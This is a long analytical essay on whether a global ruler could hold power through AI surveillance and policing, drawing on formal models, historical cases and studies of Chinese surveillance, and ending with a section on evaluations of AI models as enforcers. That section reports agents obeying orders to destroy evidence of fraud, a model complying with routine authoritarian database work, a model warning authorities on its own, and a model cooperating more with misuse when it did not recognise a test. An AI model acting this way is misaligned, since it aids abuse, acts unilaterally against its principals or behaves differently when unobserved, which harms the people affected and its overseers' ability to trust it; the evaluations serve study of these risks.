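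The slides then replace the voters with "Leviathans", rulers who want only revenue. An unconstrained Leviathan would want a world empire, so the model adds a constraint: each ruler must keep a share δ of his subjects above a minimum level of well-being, u₀. The cheapest people to satisfy live near the centre, and the most distant supporter lives δ/(2N) away from it. That person's well-being limits the tax. The rulers jointly choose N to maximise revenue minus cost, which gives aδ/(2N²) = k, or

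N = √(aδ/2k).

If rulers need the support of half their subjects, the number of states will be the best one for the citizens. If they need the support of fewer, states will be fewer and larger than the citizens would want.

The slides count 195 sovereign states in 2012. In the model, the number of states varies with the square root of the share of subjects whose support a ruler needs, so going from 195 states to one requires that share to fall by a factor of 195², or 38,025. If today's rulers need the support of half their subjects, a world ruler would have to rule with the support of one person in 76,050, or about 105,000 people in a population of eight billion. Because the number of states must be a whole number, rulers would already prefer one state to two at double that share. A hundred thousand people could not police the world themselves, but they might be enough to design, command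 and repair machines that did.

Automation would lower δ, but if it also made government cheaper, k would fall and the number of states, N, would rise, because small states could then afford what only large ones could before. A hundredfold fall in k would multiply N by ten. Defence is the slides' example of a cost worth sharing, and a world state with no foreign enemies would need much less of it. Indoctrination could help the ruler by reducing a, the weight people give to their differences. Frightening his supporters into accepting a lower u₀ would let him tax them more, but it would not change N, because u₀ does not appear in the formula for N.

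The formula's main weakness for this purpose is its assumption that people outside the ruler's share pay their taxes, never revolt, and cost nothing to keep down. An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book objects to this assumption. The reviewer argues that a dictator has to leave nobody with enough reason to revolt, so everyone must stay above the minimum. If so, δ is 1, and dictators would produce about 41% more states than the number that is best for citizens. The model also leaves out conquest, because the rulers in the slides divide the map by agreement, like Europe's intermarried royal families.

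The figure of 105,000 is therefore best read as the smallest number of people who would have to be content if the ruler could safely ignore everyone else. Whether he could safely ignore them depends on how well he can repress them.

### Stopping opposition before it organises

New technology often helps both a government and its opponents. Phones, for example, help protesters find each other but also help the police find them. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) models both effects. A government chooses an amount of preventive repression, r, which has probability S(r) of stopping the opposition from organising. The opposition chooses an effort, p, which has probability G(p) of bringing down the government if repression fails. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and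 better technology makes both repression and opposition easier.

The government represses more when it expects more opposition, but the opposition tries less when it expects more repression, because its effort is wasted if the police arrive first. As a result, better technology always increases repression and the chance of stopping the opposition early, while the opposition's effort may rise or fall.

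Dragu and Lupu give an example in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t, where t is the level of technology. The government's best reply is r = tp and the opposition's is p = t(1 − r). Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), so the government falls with probability t/(1 + t²)².

| Technology (t) | Repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance that the government falls |
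|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The danger to the government peaks at t = √(1/3), or about 0.58, and then declines. Dragu and Lupu describe this as the point where fear of repression makes the opposition reduce its effort. In their example, however, the opposition keeps trying harder until t = 1. The government becomes safer between 0.58 and 1 because repression grows faster than opposition.

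Much the same happens when technology helps only the opposition. In that version, the government falls with probability t/(1 + t)². This probability rises until t = 1 and then declines, because the government responds with more repression. The extra repression takes resources, so the government would still rather block the technology. Dragu and Lupu expect governments that can choose which technologies to allow to last longer. A world state would be in the best position to choose, because there would be no other country where people could develop banned technology and smuggle it in.

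These results support the claim that surveillance can keep an unwanted ruler in power, but with two large reservations. First, the variable t has no units, so nobody can say whether present technology corresponds to 0.3 or 3. Second, the police are not players in the game. Dragu and Lupu acknowledge that rulers have to pay their agents and bear the losses when agents disobey, but the model includes all of this in the cost of repression. At t = 10, where the opposition has almost given up, a ruler's guards are probably a greater threat to him than the opposition is.

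The model also implies that a world state could be very repressive even if it rarely used violence. Massacres and mass arrests usually come after people have started to protest, so a government that prevents protest has less reason to resort to them. Dragu and Lupu suggest this may partly explain the reported decline in violent human rights abuses.

### What frightened people hide

To prevent opposition, a ruler has to know who might join it. Dragu and Lupu quote the economist Ronald Wintrobe's point that dictators cannot tell whether the people really worship them or do so "because they command such worship". In 1988 Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on extending his rule over Chile, confident that he would win. He lost, after 15 years in which Chileans had good reason to hide their opinions.

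The economist Timur Kuran calls this sort of concealment preference falsification. Officials do it too. A district chief who wants to keep his post has reason to report that his district is content, and his superiors have the same reason to pass the report on. The ruler then doesn't know what his subjects or his officials really think.

Dragu and Lupu think digital technology may ease the problem. Listening to every call on a landline network would have cost too much, but software can search digital messages cheaply. A government can let people complain online, learn from the complaints, and remove only the posts that might bring a crowd together. They cite China as an example.

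Surveillance seems better at stopping officials from distorting reports than at revealing what ordinary subjects think. If recordings go straight to the capital, the district chief can no longer alter them on the way. But subjects still decide what to say, and they will be more careful when they know they are being recorded. Software trained on their conversations might learn how frightened people talk rather than what they think. The ruler could learn more from things that are harder to fake, such as where people go and whom they meet. He could also watch them secretly, but once he starts arresting people for what he sees, they will work out what he can see.

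Even an accurate record of everyone's opinions would not reliably predict a revolt, because whether people revolt depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, one person would protest alone, another would join if one person were already protesting, another if two were, and so on. Everyone ends up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first protester stays alone. Almost no survey, however intrusive, could distinguish the two towns. Kuran used thresholds like these to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who took part.

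A ruler with constant surveillance does not have to predict which town he is in, because he can wait for the first protester and remove that person before anyone else sees. Pinochet did not have this advantage. Surveillance can therefore reduce the danger of hidden opinions without revealing them, but the ruler needs someone, or something, close enough to reach every first protester quickly.

### Enforcers for eight billion people

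Past regimes and occupations give a rough idea of how many people it would take to rule the world by force. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants for a population of about 16.4 million. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, collected similar ratios for police forces, occupations and campaigns against insurgents. Applied to eight billion people, these ratios give the following numbers.

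| Case | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for the world |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Police in the United States | 2.3 | 18 million |
| Stasi, full-time staff | 5.5 | 44 million |
| Indian forces in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 46 million |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 53 million |
| Stasi, staff and informants | 17 | 130 million |
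| British-led forces in Malaya (1952) and Northern Ireland | 20 | 160 million |

The rows count different kinds of personnel. The Stasi figure leaves out the ordinary police and several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers who were also in the country, while Quinlivan's figures for Malaya and Northern Ireland combine soldiers and police. He calls his cases suggestive and says that the forces did not always win. According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a later study of seven military operations, the often-quoted standard of 20 per 1,000 rests on questionable assumptions. So 160 million is a guess at the scale, and the true requirement could easily be half or double that.

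The difficulty for a world state is finding enforcers who would side with the ruler, not the number it would need. Even 160 million would be only 2% of humanity, and East Germany had nearly that share of its people working for the Stasi in some way. But if the ruler recruited only from his own country, he would need almost half the population of the United States, children included, or about one person in nine in China or India. Soldiers serving abroad also need time at home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed at once on six-month tours, each soldier gets a year between tours. On that schedule, keeping 160 million soldiers in the field would take 480 million.

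Harshness does not seem to reduce the number of troops needed by much. Quinlivan notes that the campaign in Punjab was notorious for disappearances and summary executions but still needed 115,000 men. He explains that forces have to grow with the population because most troops guard and control the people among whom insurgents might find support, rather than chase the insurgents themselves. The number of insurgents therefore hardly affects the number of troops.

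AI could make the biggest difference to the calculation here. If sensors could watch a village, the ruler would need no garrison there and could send a unit only when something happened. The size of the force would then depend more on the number of incidents than on the number of inhabitants. If one American in a hundred were willing to serve, or about 3.4 million people, machines would have to do about 98% of the work of a force of 160 million. That is a demanding target, and it includes the tasks that are probably hardest to automate, like searching a house or holding a street against a crowd.

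### Leipzig, October 1989

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance systems in history, and it still failed. Through September 1989, people in Leipzig gathered to march after Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church. The Stasi had informants among the opposition groups and knew about the marches. The authorities assembled several thousand police, soldiers and members of the workers' militia for 9 October. Many in the city expected a massacre like the one in Beijing that June.

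About 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Some militiamen had stayed away. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city centre. Helmut Hackenberg, standing in for the district party chief, telephoned Berlin for a decision. When none came in time, he ordered his forces to hold back. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

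The regime had enough information and had armed men in place, but it lacked people willing to order them to shoot. It also could no longer count on Moscow to rescue it if they gave the order. Nobody staged a coup, but the men who could have stopped the march let it pass, which is the kind of disloyalty Paine describes.

Machines might have replaced the absent militiamen, but it is less clear that they would have overcome the hesitation of Hackenberg and his superiors. Someone would still have had to give the order, unless the regime had decided in advance that its machines should fire on any crowd that ignored a warning. Such a rule removes the hesitation that saved the marchers, but it also commits the ruler to killing tens of thousands of people even when he might prefer to negotiate.

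Leipzig is weak evidence that soldiers generally refuse. In Beijing four months earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators, but the government replaced him and found other units that obeyed. A large army can withstand some refusals because it has other commanders to call on. The comparison makes it hard to argue that human enforcement must fail, but it suggests that the outcome can depend on a few people at the top, whom a ruler would still need after replacing his police with machines.

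### Ruling through local elites

Many empires ruled with far fewer enforcers than the table implies. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service had roughly a thousand members, nearly all of them British, for a population of about 300 million. The same ratio would give a world state some 27,000 senior officials. The British could rule with so few because hundreds of princes governed their own states, landlords and village headmen collected revenue, and Indians made up most of the police and most of the army.

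Indirect rule of this kind is a problem for the tyranny warning as well as the feasibility claim. An empire whose rulers mainly want taxes and no unrest does not need to control every club and family, and its subjects may notice it only occasionally. British rule in India was often brutal, but it was not totalitarian. So a world ruler who demanded little might need neither a world community nor a total police state.

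Indirect rule relies on the cooperation of those who control the people rather than on the people's loyalty. When Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army rebelled in 1857, the British needed other Indian soldiers, many from Punjab, to help defeat them. By 1947 too few Indians were willing to keep cooperating, and the British left. *Political agenda effect and state centralization* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2020) treats the delegation of rule and authority as a feature of states that are not centralised. If a world state delegated power to local rulers, they would be the hardest groups for it to coerce, and if it could not coerce them, it would not be a world state.

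How serious this problem is depends on what the ruler wants. Local elites will often collect taxes for a ruler if they can keep a share. They have much less reason to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, since a secret bomb would free them from his control. Inspection by machines might let the ruler check on disarmament directly and leave everything else to local governments. Such a state would need far fewer enforcers than the Stasi's ratio suggests, but it would leave in place armed local governments, each with its own police and a population more loyal to it than to the ruler.

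### Speer on coercion and unity

Everything so far assumes that the subjects remain hostile. But Speer concluded from the American Civil War that coercion can create unity. He complained that critics of world government cited the war as though it had invalidated the American experiment, when it had been an important step in the country's constitutional development.

The Civil War settled the question of secession. No state has seriously tried to leave since 1865, and few Americans now feel that force keeps them in the Union. If force can do this within a few generations, a world state might need its police only until a community had formed under their protection. The feasibility claim would then fail because the community would form after the state, a possibility the realists underestimated.

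But the Union had a community before it used force. About 22 million people lived in the states that stayed in it. The Confederacy had 9 million, including some 3.5 million enslaved people who had every reason to want it to lose. White Northerners and Southerners also shared a language, a religion and the history of the Revolution. The Union's army came from a united majority coercing a minority much like itself, and a world state without a world community has no such majority to draw on.

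Federal troops stopped protecting the South's Republican governments in 1877, and white Southerners soon took the vote from most Black citizens. The national government had enough force to hold the Southern states in the Union but not enough will to keep enforcing equal rights there, and white Northerners and white Southerners reconciled partly because it stopped trying. A world ruler who wanted conquered peoples to become loyal might have to make similar bargains with the strongest of them and sacrifice the interests of the weaker ones.

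## Field studies of AI surveillance and policing

China is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of automated enforcement. It has about 1.4 billion people, roughly a sixth of humanity, and its police have spent over twenty years adding databases, cameras and now AI to their work. Most of the good field studies are therefore about China, although Russia and Iran use some of the same methods.

Enforcement involves collecting data on people, identifying the people in it, judging their conduct, seizing those who have broken a rule, and punishing them. Machines are much better at some of these jobs than at others. A ruler who has automated only the first three still needs a great many willing people to make arrests and run prisons.

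### From the camera to the cell

The fullest recent account of how China automates these jobs is *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They relied on Chinese media reports, police announcements and procurement documents, and warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate. Some of the systems may work less well than their owners claim.

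Cameras and other sensors collect more data than human watchers could, although China also relies on millions of informants and local officials to report on people. Skynet, a national camera project that began in 2011, had 20 million cameras by 2017, according to a state magazine. One later estimate is 600 million, or one for every two or three people. In Pudong, a district of Shanghai, a control centre called the City Brain drew on at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. One of the district's towns ordered software in 2023 to find illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres.

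Software also does much of the identifying. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that the system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The police also have to connect a face with records that other departments and cities hold, quickly enough to act, which is harder than recognising it. Many police bureaus said in 2025 that they were using the language model DeepSeek to help analyse their data, but Ryan and colleagues regard such uses of generative AI as still at an early stage.

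A Russian case shows how little a person has to do to attract this kind of attention. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro a week later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition and ruled that Russia had violated his rights. Glukhin protested alone, which made him the kind of first protester a ruler would want to remove before others join in. But by the time police arrested him, other people had seen the pictures too.

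Chinese courts and prosecutors have automated some of the work of judging. The Supreme People's Court told all courts in 2022 to develop AI systems by 2025, although it said that AI would never make rulings. In Shanghai, a program called the 206 System reviews evidence and advises on whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully explain its data, methods or accuracy.

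Shanghai's prosecutors also use a model that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model has to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a senior official. A person still decides, but the process leaves a record of who wanted leniency. A ruler could use such records to find officials who sympathise with the people they are supposed to punish, long before machines could replace those officials. In Xinjiang, the western region where the state has imposed mass surveillance and detention on the Uyghurs, police officers still made the arrests but had little say in whom they arrested. They had orders to follow a program that flagged people as high-risk, even though early versions misclassified some of them.

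Humans still do almost all the work of seizing people. The Chinese police drones watch and report, and officers make the arrests. Machines can already kill, as in 2016, when Dallas police used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman. In the war in Ukraine, both armies attack with drones every day, and some drones can complete the last part of an attack without a pilot once a person has chosen the target. An arrest is harder than an attack because the machine has to get through a door, pick one person out of a household and bring that person out alive. A ruler who relied on machines too early could therefore kill people more easily than arrest them. His rule would probably be bloodier, and he would have fewer prisoners to question about their associates.

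Some punishments do not require an arrest. A camera can find an illegally parked car and a computer can fine the owner. Iran has tried something similar with its dress code. The police text the owner of a car in which a woman has uncovered her hair, and they can impound the car if it happens again. Many women in Tehran have kept uncovering their hair, and in December 2024 the authorities held back a harsher law. Iran could apparently detect many more breaches than it was willing or able to punish.

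Prisons have automated surveillance more than guarding. Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. One of them, Yancheng Prison, was installing a system to track inmates around the clock and write a daily report on each one. At Panyu Prison, facial-recognition software flagged inmates who seemed angry at roll call, and a psychologist then intervened. Such systems could let fewer guards supervise more prisoners, but someone still has to respond to the alerts.

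Online censorship is probably the most automated kind of enforcement, because the offence, the evidence and the penalty are all digital. Software can find a banned post and delete it within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still needed people for the cultural and political judgement that the software lacked. The researchers expect this need to shrink.

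### How much AI reduces unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether these systems suppress unrest in China, since China's owning them does not prove that they do. They combined news-based records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then picked out the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI.

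They first found that local governments buy more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This makes the effect of AI hard to measure. The places that buy the most AI are often those with the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protests.

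Beraja and colleagues used weather, which governments can't control, to test whether AI reduces unrest. Some weather makes local unrest more likely on days when people are also protesting elsewhere in China. Such weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and an equivalent increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

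These estimates come from a careful design, but they are modest. The simplest version of the main result is statistically weak, though it becomes somewhat stronger after adjusting for differences in population. The estimates also cover only the unrest prompted by good protest weather. Preventing a quarter or half of that unrest would help a mayor, but a ruler without consent needs surveillance that finds nearly all organised opposition while it is still small. Beraja and colleagues excluded national events, so their results do not show how well the technology would work against a movement to bring down the government. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

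The staffing results may matter more for a world state. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. AI seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who interpret its output, so the police came to rely more on office staff and less on street officers.

The study also bears on Morgenthau's condition that a conqueror must keep his technological lead. AI firms that won security contracts after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression helped pay for technical progress, but it also put the results on the world market, where rivals could buy them. A world state would not have that problem, but it might have less reason to keep improving equipment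 that already worked, because governments in the study bought most after unrest.

### Surveillance instead of welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, asked what a government does once it has better information about its citizens. A ruler who cannot tell radicals from moderates has to keep nearly everyone fairly content, for example with welfare and public services, so that the moderates do not join a revolt. Better information lets the ruler identify and arrest the radicals and spend less on everybody else.

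Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that linked population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Counties received these systems at different times, so Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in the early counties with changes in the others over the same years. The method works if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new systems, and their trends did look similar before the systems arrived.

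Around 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then spent 4% to 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method. About 660 pilot counties got street cameras in three waves between 2008 and 2012. In these counties, recorded political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. Xu calls this almost a doubling, but it is an increase of about three-quarters. That is only about 60 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, but the list behind the figure contains just 4,531 usable cases from 12 years and must miss many people.

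Dragu and Lupu's model predicts that better technology will increase preventive repression, and the arrests fit that prediction. Xu also found an effect on welfare spending, which the model leaves out. In counties with the first-phase systems, annual security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county than it would otherwise have been, while spending on welfare, education and agriculture was about 45 million yuan lower. The education difference was small enough to be chance. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The savings exceeded the extra security spending, so a shift of money to the police cannot fully explain them.

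The evidence on welfare is weaker than the evidence on repression. The spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended. For the street cameras, Xu measured public benefits partly by harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops, which depend on many things besides what a county government provides. The number of pupils in schools did not change noticeably. But if Xu is right, surveillance reduces a ruler's need to win consent through public benefits, so even subjects who never oppose him receive less.

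Police still had to act on what the Golden Shield found. When a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system automatically alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more activists than the others. Xu could not tell whether the police had already caught most of the dissidents or the remaining ones had learned to hide. The other counties may also have caught up by installing cameras of their own. The explanation matters for a world state, because a method that opponents learn to avoid within five years is a poor basis for ruling for generations. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters but the effect fades as they get used to it. In a talk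 listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu concluded more confidently that digital surveillance discourages political participation and is unobtrusive enough to spread without much resistance.

### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders pay too much attention to the technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. He pieced together its size from local government yearbooks and gazettes, where sensitive details sometimes slip through.

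In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that the largest group of informants (*xinxiyuan*) makes up between 0.7% and 1.1% of the population. Most of them are unpaid. Two watch lists cover slightly under 1% of the population, so China seems to have about one of these informants for every person on the lists. These figures exclude the informants that the police run themselves. The table also includes the "grid attendants", who patrol neighbourhoods of roughly 1,000 people each and report problems through a phone app.

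| Group | China | Same ratio for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| People on the two watch lists | 7.3 to 12.7 million | 42 to 73 million |
| *Xinxiyuan* informants | 9.8 to 15.4 million | 56 to 88 million |
| Uniformed police | 2 million | 11 million |
| Grid attendants, if every grid has one | 1.4 million | 8 million |

China has fewer uniformed police per person than the United States. Pei thinks it can manage with so few because the Communist Party shares the work of surveillance among its members and committees in villages, universities, factories and neighbourhoods. The party can reward people who help and damage the careers of those who refuse. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. Doing this for everyone on the two lists of targets at once would require 36 to 64 million people.

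Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what the *xinxiyuan* (informants) report concerns known enemies such as dissidents. From the rest, the government learns what is going on in society and where trouble may be starting. Cameras would miss much of this, because people complain to neighbours and colleagues where no camera can hear them. People can also see most cameras, but they do not know which of their colleagues are informants.

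Pei concludes that other governments can buy China's equipment but cannot match its level of control, because they "cannot import the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). A world ruler could install cameras in Lagos and São Paulo within a few years, but he would have no party there with decades of influence over people's jobs and families. He would have to build one from people who do not want him to rule them.

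Pei may underestimate the technology. He says its details are secret, so his sources cover the people much more than the equipment. His book also came out before Chinese police began to adopt DeepSeek in 2025. He told Cheung that the grid system struggles partly because it is hard to combine so many reports, and language models are good at that kind of work. Beraja and colleagues found a drop in police hiring, which also suggests that machines can replace some labour, although there they replaced patrol officers rather than informants.

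Language is another obstacle to automation. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot yet monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean well enough for the Chinese state, because companies have little reason to pay for models in such small languages. The state is therefore supporting the development of its own models. A world ruler would need to monitor thousands of languages. Until his models could do this, he would depend on native speakers, who would usually come from the groups he wanted to watch.

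The system could also have too many people to watch. Pei thinks it works well when about 1% of the population needs watching but could become overwhelmed at 2%. In a world state without a world community, the share would presumably start well above 2%. AI could probably follow far more people than human teams can, but the ruler would also need more people to question, arrest and guard them, and there is much less evidence that those jobs can be automated. Pei also expects local governments, which pay for about 85% of China's domestic security, to struggle to maintain high-tech systems if the economy stagnates. These systems need regular upkeep because, for instance, facial-recognition cameras stop working when they get dirty.

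### The protests of November 2022

In late November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Within days people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities were protesting against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper.

China's surveillance did not prevent the protests. Pei told Cheung that the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. Most of the protesters had probably never been on a watch list, and they did not need an organisation because they were all reacting to the same news. He said the response was also slow because the protests spread on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks that if a government does not crack down within 24 hours, others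 will imitate the protesters. As in Leipzig, the delay came from a shortage of people with the authority to decide, so better cameras would not have removed it.

Surveillance worked much better after the protests. Ryan and colleagues report that the police traced protesters, including some who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer, and visited them at home to warn them against protesting again. Pei says that a mask or hat can make a face very hard for a camera to recognise. Both accounts may be correct, since a mask doesn't stop a phone from revealing where its owner has been. To avoid being traced, a protester would have had to hide from every system at once, which few people who join a vigil on impulse think to do.

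The government also dropped most of the lockdown rules in early December, so the protesters had largely got what they wanted by the time the warnings could deter them from protesting again. Nobody can say how much the warnings and the concession each contributed to the calm that followed. Some protesters had called for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to step down, but most seem to have wanted an end to the lockdowns, which he could grant without losing power. Subjects who object to the existence of a world state would be much harder to satisfy.

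We can't infer from one failure how often surveillance succeeds, because protests that the police prevent usually leave no public record. But the episode suggests that a state can identify the people in a large crowd afterward much more easily than it can stop the crowd from forming. A strong government can survive this way if it gets through the first few days, but a weaker one may fall before it has identified the people in the pictures.

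### Existing states and a foreign ruler

All these systems serve states that governed their territory long before they had AI. Most of China's police, officials and informants share a nationality and a language with the people they watch. Pei thinks some citizens accept the surveillance because they believe it prevents crime, and that a booming economy has done much to keep the party in power since 1989. A foreign or global ruler would start without these advantages, so China's success does not show that one could do the same. The Chinese government finds it much harder to watch its opponents abroad, where it has less influence over people and no comparable organisation.

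Of these cases, Xinjiang comes closest to a state ruling a people who reject it. China developed its most intrusive surveillance there before extending it to other regions, and the Uyghurs have not been able to mount a serious challenge. But the Uyghurs number only about 12 million, or one for every 115 or so other citizens of China. The government could send police, officials and money from the rest of the country, much as the Union could draw on a loyal majority in the American Civil War. Xinjiang therefore did not test whether machines could take the place of a loyal majority, as they would have to for a ruler whom most of the world rejected.

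## Tests of whether AI systems would obey as enforcers

A ruler whom most of the world rejects would have to trust his machines more than China has to trust its police, because he would have no loyal majority to rely on. If he ordered machines to clear a square, they could fail him by refusing, by clearing it and then arresting everyone in the surrounding streets, or by standing aside because they secretly served one of his generals.

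Researchers have looked for all three failures, mostly in language models that write text and code or operate software. Their results are most relevant to AI that would do the work of a police state's analysts, clerks and dispatchers. They apply to armed robots only if similar models end up directing the robots, which seems likely but is a guess.

### Models that refuse to help take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. None of the requests named a method, so a model could not object that the method was violent or illegal. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those to weaken someone, and 23.6% of those to take power from someone. When the request was to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the victim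 was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society.

So the models usually gave some help even to users who wanted to take power from a society. But many of the requests, such as those about rank at work or media attention, were much milder than a tyrant's would be.

Models refuse to help with violent crimes much more reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help breaking the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But Dragu and Lupu's model implies that a government that prevents protest has less need for massacres. Many of its orders would be routine requests to sort records and match names.

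Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested both kinds of request. In March 2026 he ran 138 scenarios, inspired by the methods of past authoritarian regimes, on five models. Two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, resisted every direct request. GPT-5.4, for example, declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify the organisers by their faces. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

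These differences almost vanished when Hall asked for routine technical work on systems with an obvious authoritarian purpose, and all five models did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4 repaired a fault in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Human bureaucracies have the same weakness, since a clerk who would never arrest a dissident may still keep the card index that lets someone else do it. A ruler could probably get much of his enforcement done by models that would refuse if he described the whole job.

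He could also choose which model to use. In July 2026, Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* republished the results of a later version of Hall's test, which covered 20 models. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 resisted 91.3% of the requests, while Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick resisted none. The article contradicts itself about some of the detailed results, so only the overall scores are of much use. It argues that the most capable models refuse the most, but in its own table DeepSeek V4 Pro is strong at programming and resisted only 11.7% of the requests.

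*I must delete the evidence* (2026) found a similar spread among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In ten runs per model, a fictional chief executive ordered the agents to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and the Chinese model GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Grok 4 obeyed five times. Claude Sonnet 4 never obeyed, and in some runs it tried to warn other employees or the authorities. A ruler would find such warnings worse than a refusal, because they could expose an operation before it started.

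Some of these tests may overstate how often models refuse. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, discusses an experiment in which the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse after Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that a response can be worded as a refusal and still contain usable instructions. Martorell and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a response as a refusal only if it contained no substantial help.

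The researchers also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the request came from an AI agent instead of a person. In an automated police force, machines would get most of their orders from other machines, so the force's own structure could cause refusals. Models also refused much more often in some languages than in others, and the languages differed from model to model. They might therefore obey an order in one province and refuse it in another where the language is different.

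### Rules that an owner can change

Models refuse such requests largely because their developers train them to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, calls this conscientious objection, which people normally reserve for soldiers, doctors and others whose conscience they respect.

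The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that nobody should ever use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that humanity should control how AI is used. In its principles for work with governments, OpenAI also refuses to support mass domestic surveillance. The word "domestic" could matter a great deal, because a ruler who is still conquering the world mostly wants to watch foreigners, whom the principle as worded does not cover. It would cover everyone once he had succeeded, but he would then be unlikely to follow it.

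A model that kept to these rules under pressure would give the ruler the same trouble that East Germany's leaders had in Leipzig. But a company can also leave out the training that makes a model refuse. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the finished model with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training. The finished model declined to run harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was well short of the skill needed to run one by itself, but later models may have that skill.

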